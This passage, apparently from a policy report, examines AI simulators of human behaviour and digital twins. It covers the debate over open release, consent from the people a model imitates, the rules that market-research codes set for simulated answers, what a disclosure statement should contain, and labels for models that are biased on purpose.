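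Because Centaur is openly available, outside researchers could run it themselves, and they discovered that it adapted poorly when it played a game by making its own choices. If a company keeps its simulator private, a regulator has to trust the company's account of its accuracy or negotiate access. However, nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if its makers later learn of a dangerous use.

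Restricting access slows down people who couldn't build a simulator themselves, but it may leave the technique to large companies. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first surveys. At that rate, 1,000 participants cost $60,000, which a bank can afford far more easily than a small consumer group can. Three of the researchers helped found the digital-twin company Simile, and a fourth owns part of it. Simile isn't allowed to use the interviews, because participants consented only to academic research. That condition also seems to exclude a regulator that wants to test a label, unless it works with a university.

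As a compromise, builders could keep a model on their own computers, let approved users such as regulators and consumer groups send it questions, and record what they ask. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, researchers who want to use the interview-based simulations must already apply and give strict assurances. A model's host can check the questions but not how people use the answers. A request to find the least understood of 500 order pages would stand out, but a request to find the most profitable one would look like ordinary marketing.

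### Whether to build them at all

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors raised a more basic objection in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development" and said researchers need to understand its effects well enough to prevent foreseeable harm. They were also concerned that people mistake a language model's fluent text for the words of someone who means them. Human simulators make this mistake more likely because they are designed to answer as people would.

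The objection allows the work under a condition, but that condition is demanding. Researchers who release a general model of human choice can hardly foresee everything sellers will do with it.

Models of human behaviour are much older than language models. Prospect theory predicts people's mistakes, and few would call it unethical to publish it. But unlike a formula, a language model can hold a conversation, pose as a customer and answer questions about products its designers never considered.

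Defenders of the research can also argue that sellers will study their customers' mistakes anyway, so stopping public research would leave regulators knowing less than the companies they regulate. This is a good reason to study how simulators work and where they fail, but it gives less support for publishing a finished tool that finds customers too tired to notice a fee.

The objection seems strongest against simulators that pose as human in conversation or copy a named person. A model that only gives the odds of someone pressing one button or another can't deceive anyone in that way, though it can still help a seller. A narrow rule against impersonation would be easier to enforce than a ban on research, because an investigator could check by talking to the system. Centaur and the interview-based twins both came after the bright line, so researchers have not treated it as a ban.

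### Consent from the people a model imitates

In *Mimetic Models*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) discuss models that imitate one particular person. They distinguish the person imitated (the target) from the model's creator, the operator who uses it, and anyone who interacts with it. In the bank trial, the customers were the targets and the bank was the operator. The customers never interacted with their twins, so they had no chance to notice them.

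One danger is that an operator can rehearse on a model of the person they want to influence. In one of the paper's examples, a job applicant practises on a model of the interviewer until they find the answers and tone that work best. Someone trying to learn what sways a real person usually gets few attempts and reveals something about themselves in the process, but they can test a model as often as they like at no risk.

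Testing sales pitches on a customer's twin can help a seller even if the twin predicts the customer's reactions poorly. Suppose a typical pitch has a 10% chance of working on the customer. The seller tries 50 pitches on the twin and uses the one that does best. If the twin's reactions correlate at only 0.20 with the customer's, and both follow a bell curve, the chosen pitch has about a 20% chance of working.

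McIlroy-Young and colleagues think consent is a concern even when all the data are public, as with the customer twins built from Reddit posts. Even if a company's staff may read anyone's posts without asking, people who post in public have not necessarily agreed to be modeled, because a model can find patterns that no reader would notice. Removing names may not be enough to protect them either, because models of individual chess players can be accurate enough to identify a player from a moderate number of games.

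Park and colleagues worked with their university's ethics board for more than six months on a fuller form of consent. They told participants that the simulations would imitate how participants might behave, that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more about them. The researchers first used GPT-4o and now run the same interviews through Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the researchers have promised that for 25 years they will do their best to honour requests to remove data.

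Withdrawal can make a real difference. With a person's interview and survey answers, the simulation matched 72.8% of their answers to other survey questions. With only demographic facts, it matched 60.4%, hardly better than the 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer. Deleting someone's interview and survey answers would therefore remove nearly all of the simulation's advantage over guessing. (The extra information did not improve predictions of choices in games played for real money.)

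How easily a builder can delete someone's data depends on how the builder used it. Deleting the file is enough if the interview is only part of a prompt, but if the builder has trained a model on it, traces may remain in the model's parameters until the builder retrains it without that person's data. The ICC/ESOMAR international code for market researchers (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce and a research association, requires deletion after withdrawal only if it is feasible and does not compromise earlier results. *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023), from Britain's Market Research Society (MRS), recommends finding out whether a supplier deletes the data or only archives them before promising anything. Builders cannot delete or retrain copies of a model that others have already downloaded, so open release makes full withdrawal impossible.

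People may also agree to one use of a twin but not another. Someone who lets a company simulate their taste in yoghurt has not agreed to let it choose the wording of their loan offers. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, researchers need separate consent before anyone uses a person's data to try to change that person's opinions or actions. A bank that used its customers' twins to choose offers for them would need this consent if the code applied to it.

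A university's ethics board can check consent before a study begins, but customers usually can't tell whether a company has built a twin of them. Park has suggested that a simulation should belong to the person it portrays, as genetic data should. The person could then approve each use and see what others had asked their twin. The project itself does not give participants that much control, since Stanford holds the data.

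### What the professional codes require

The respondents in a March 2026 "poll" by the company Aaru were AI agents, which was disclosed at the bottom of the release. Readers who saw only the headline could have mistaken the simulation for public opinion. 50+1 (2026), which collects opinion polls, found a second case the same week and declined to include such polls.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended its rules three months later. Under its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey", and simulated respondents do not count as participants. If a study mixes human and simulated answers, researchers must make this clear and give the number of human responses.

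| Organisation | Who must comply | Main rules on simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| AAPOR | Its members | When publishing results, explain how AI generated the answers, how researchers validated its work, and its limitations |
| ICC/ESOMAR | Members of ESOMAR and of associations that adopt the code | Tell clients about any synthetic data, and tell the public if it played a "significant role" |
| MRS | Its members and partner companies | Get the client's consent, keep records of prompts and data sources, and tell the client which results AI generated |

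The ICC/ESOMAR code does not define "significant role". A company that used simulated customers to cut 500 messages to ten could argue that the simulation's role was minor because real people chose the winner from those ten. The code is spreading, however, and India's market research association planned to apply it from April 2026, according to Marketing Mind.

The rules are still changing. AAPOR (2026) has dropped its fixed five-year schedule for reviewing its code. Britain's Market Research Society planned to publish a new code at the end of 2026 that would include or refer to its AI guidance (Harding, Kolawole and Corney, *Research Policy & Standards Webinar*).

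*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by AAPOR, is more sceptical of simulated answers than the codes are. It sees particularly serious risks in using simulated answers for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. A regulator following this advice could use simulated people to find a confusing question, but not to estimate how many customers understand a fee.

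Other researchers can check some of the disclosures. If AAPOR formally investigates a complaint, its members must supply enough detail for a fellow researcher to evaluate the study. ESOMAR can investigate its members, and refusing to cooperate breaches its rules. But these associations have little power over companies that don't belong to them or to a body that adopts their rules.

The codes also mainly protect clients, research participants and readers. If an agency simulated customers to find the most confusing order page, the codes would require it to tell its client about the simulation, but not the customers who later saw the page.

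### What a useful statement contains

A company could satisfy most of these rules with a vague sentence about "validated AI respondents". The errors researchers have found show what else readers need to know.

A disclosure statement should give the exact model and version, the date and the prompt. In the test with the shopkeeper John Lin, the same description produced different framing effects in different models. When Park and colleagues used only demographic facts, the spread of Claude Opus 5.5's answers was 70% of the human spread, while GPT-4o's answers were almost as widely spread as the human answers. Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's past performance will continue.

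The source of the data also matters, because "1,000 digital twins" could mean simulations built from two-hour interviews or from seven facts about each person. When Park and colleagues gave the model only a paragraph each participant had written about themselves, its accuracy was 59.7%, slightly lower than with demographic facts alone.

Readers also need a human benchmark. In the same study, people who took the survey again two weeks later gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The results therefore look quite different depending on the comparison:

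| How to express the result | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers matched | 60% | 73% |
| Compared with people's own consistency | 76% | 92% |
| Progress from guessing the most common answer to people's own consistency | 5% | 67% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise either 73% or 92% for the same simulator. The last row is the most informative because guessing what most people would say doesn't improve that score.

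The benchmark must also suit the simulator's intended use. In five experiments, even the simulations with interview and survey answers typically exaggerated treatment effects by a factor of 4.9. A company that wants to predict the effect of a new label should therefore report how well its simulator has predicted such effects, as well as how many answers it matched.

An overall figure can hide large errors for some people. With demographic facts alone, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted education groups. Adding interview and survey answers reduced that gap to 2.7 points, but the gap between people who attended religious services more often and those who attended less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. A statement should therefore give the error for each group that matters to the decision. This requires enough people in each group, and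 a human sample of 200 would contain only about ten people from a group that makes up 5% of customers.

The share of simulated answers can completely change a result. Imagine that a company asks 200 people about a fee and adds 1,800 simulated answers. If 40% of the people misunderstand the fee but only 10% of the simulated customers do, the combined figure is

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13%.

Readers who think all 2,000 respondents are human will calculate a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The human answers alone give 40%, with a margin of about 7 points.

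Finally, the statement should list the tests the researchers ran but did not report. Simulated tests are so quick to run that someone could try 20 prompts in an afternoon and publish only the best result. If a label has no effect and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one, the chance of at least one false success in 20 tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Similar prompts tend to give similar results, so the true figure would be lower. The ICC/ESOMAR code forbids undue selectivity in published findings, but none of the three sets of rules specifically requires a list of unreported tests.

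For the imaginary prepaid card in the earlier example, a short statement might read as follows, with the model's name and version filled in:

> On 3 March, we collected 10,000 answers from [model and version], which we prompted with the ages, incomes and education of invented customers. We also collected 400 answers from people. With the old label, 70% of simulated customers and 40% of people answered correctly. With the new label, the figures were 90% and 52%. For the old label, the simulation overestimated the share of correct answers by 22 points for graduates and 38 points for everyone else. We tried three prompts, and the appendix gives all the results.

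An outside researcher could check most of this by running the simulation again, if the model was still available. The number of unreported tests is harder to verify. Researchers could register a dated plan before they start, or the company that supplies the simulator could confirm how many tests they ran. Park and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance and state which ones they added later. Their article also contains nearly everything else on this list, so such disclosure is practical for academics, though a vendor has more reason to leave out an unflattering comparison.

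### Labels for models that err on purpose

A simulator that reproduces human mistakes works as intended, but it would make a poor adviser. Someone might download one because it is free and sounds human, then use it to answer customers' questions about loans. A language model that CoBRA has made more biased may look much like any other chatbot.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how its developers tested it, could help with some of the problems of mimetic models. For a deliberately biased model, the card could state the bias, its strength and the test used to measure it, and warn against using the model for decision support. The warning could be as simple as "This model predicts what people choose, which may not be what is best for them."

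People often copy a model without its documents, so the developer should also put the warning in the model's name and in a settings file that other software can read. Websites that host models could require both. Model cards are already common, but none of the three professional codes requires such a label.

A company that buys or downloads a model can also test it. If it asks 20 questions that 70% of people get wrong, a faithful simulator would answer about six correctly, while an adviser that is right 95% of the time would answer about 19. With a pass mark of 13, only about one simulator in 800 would pass by luck. The questions should be new, in case the model has learned the answers to famous ones, and cover the kinds of mistakes that matter for the product.

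Labels prevent only accidental misuse, because a seller who wants a biased adviser will ignore them. They could also make unlabelled chatbots seem safer than they are, since ordinary chatbots pick up some human biases without anyone intending it. Every AI financial adviser should therefore be given the same test, labelled or not.

The label should warn developers only against letting the biased model give advice itself. An adviser can still use the model's predictions to correct customers' mistakes.
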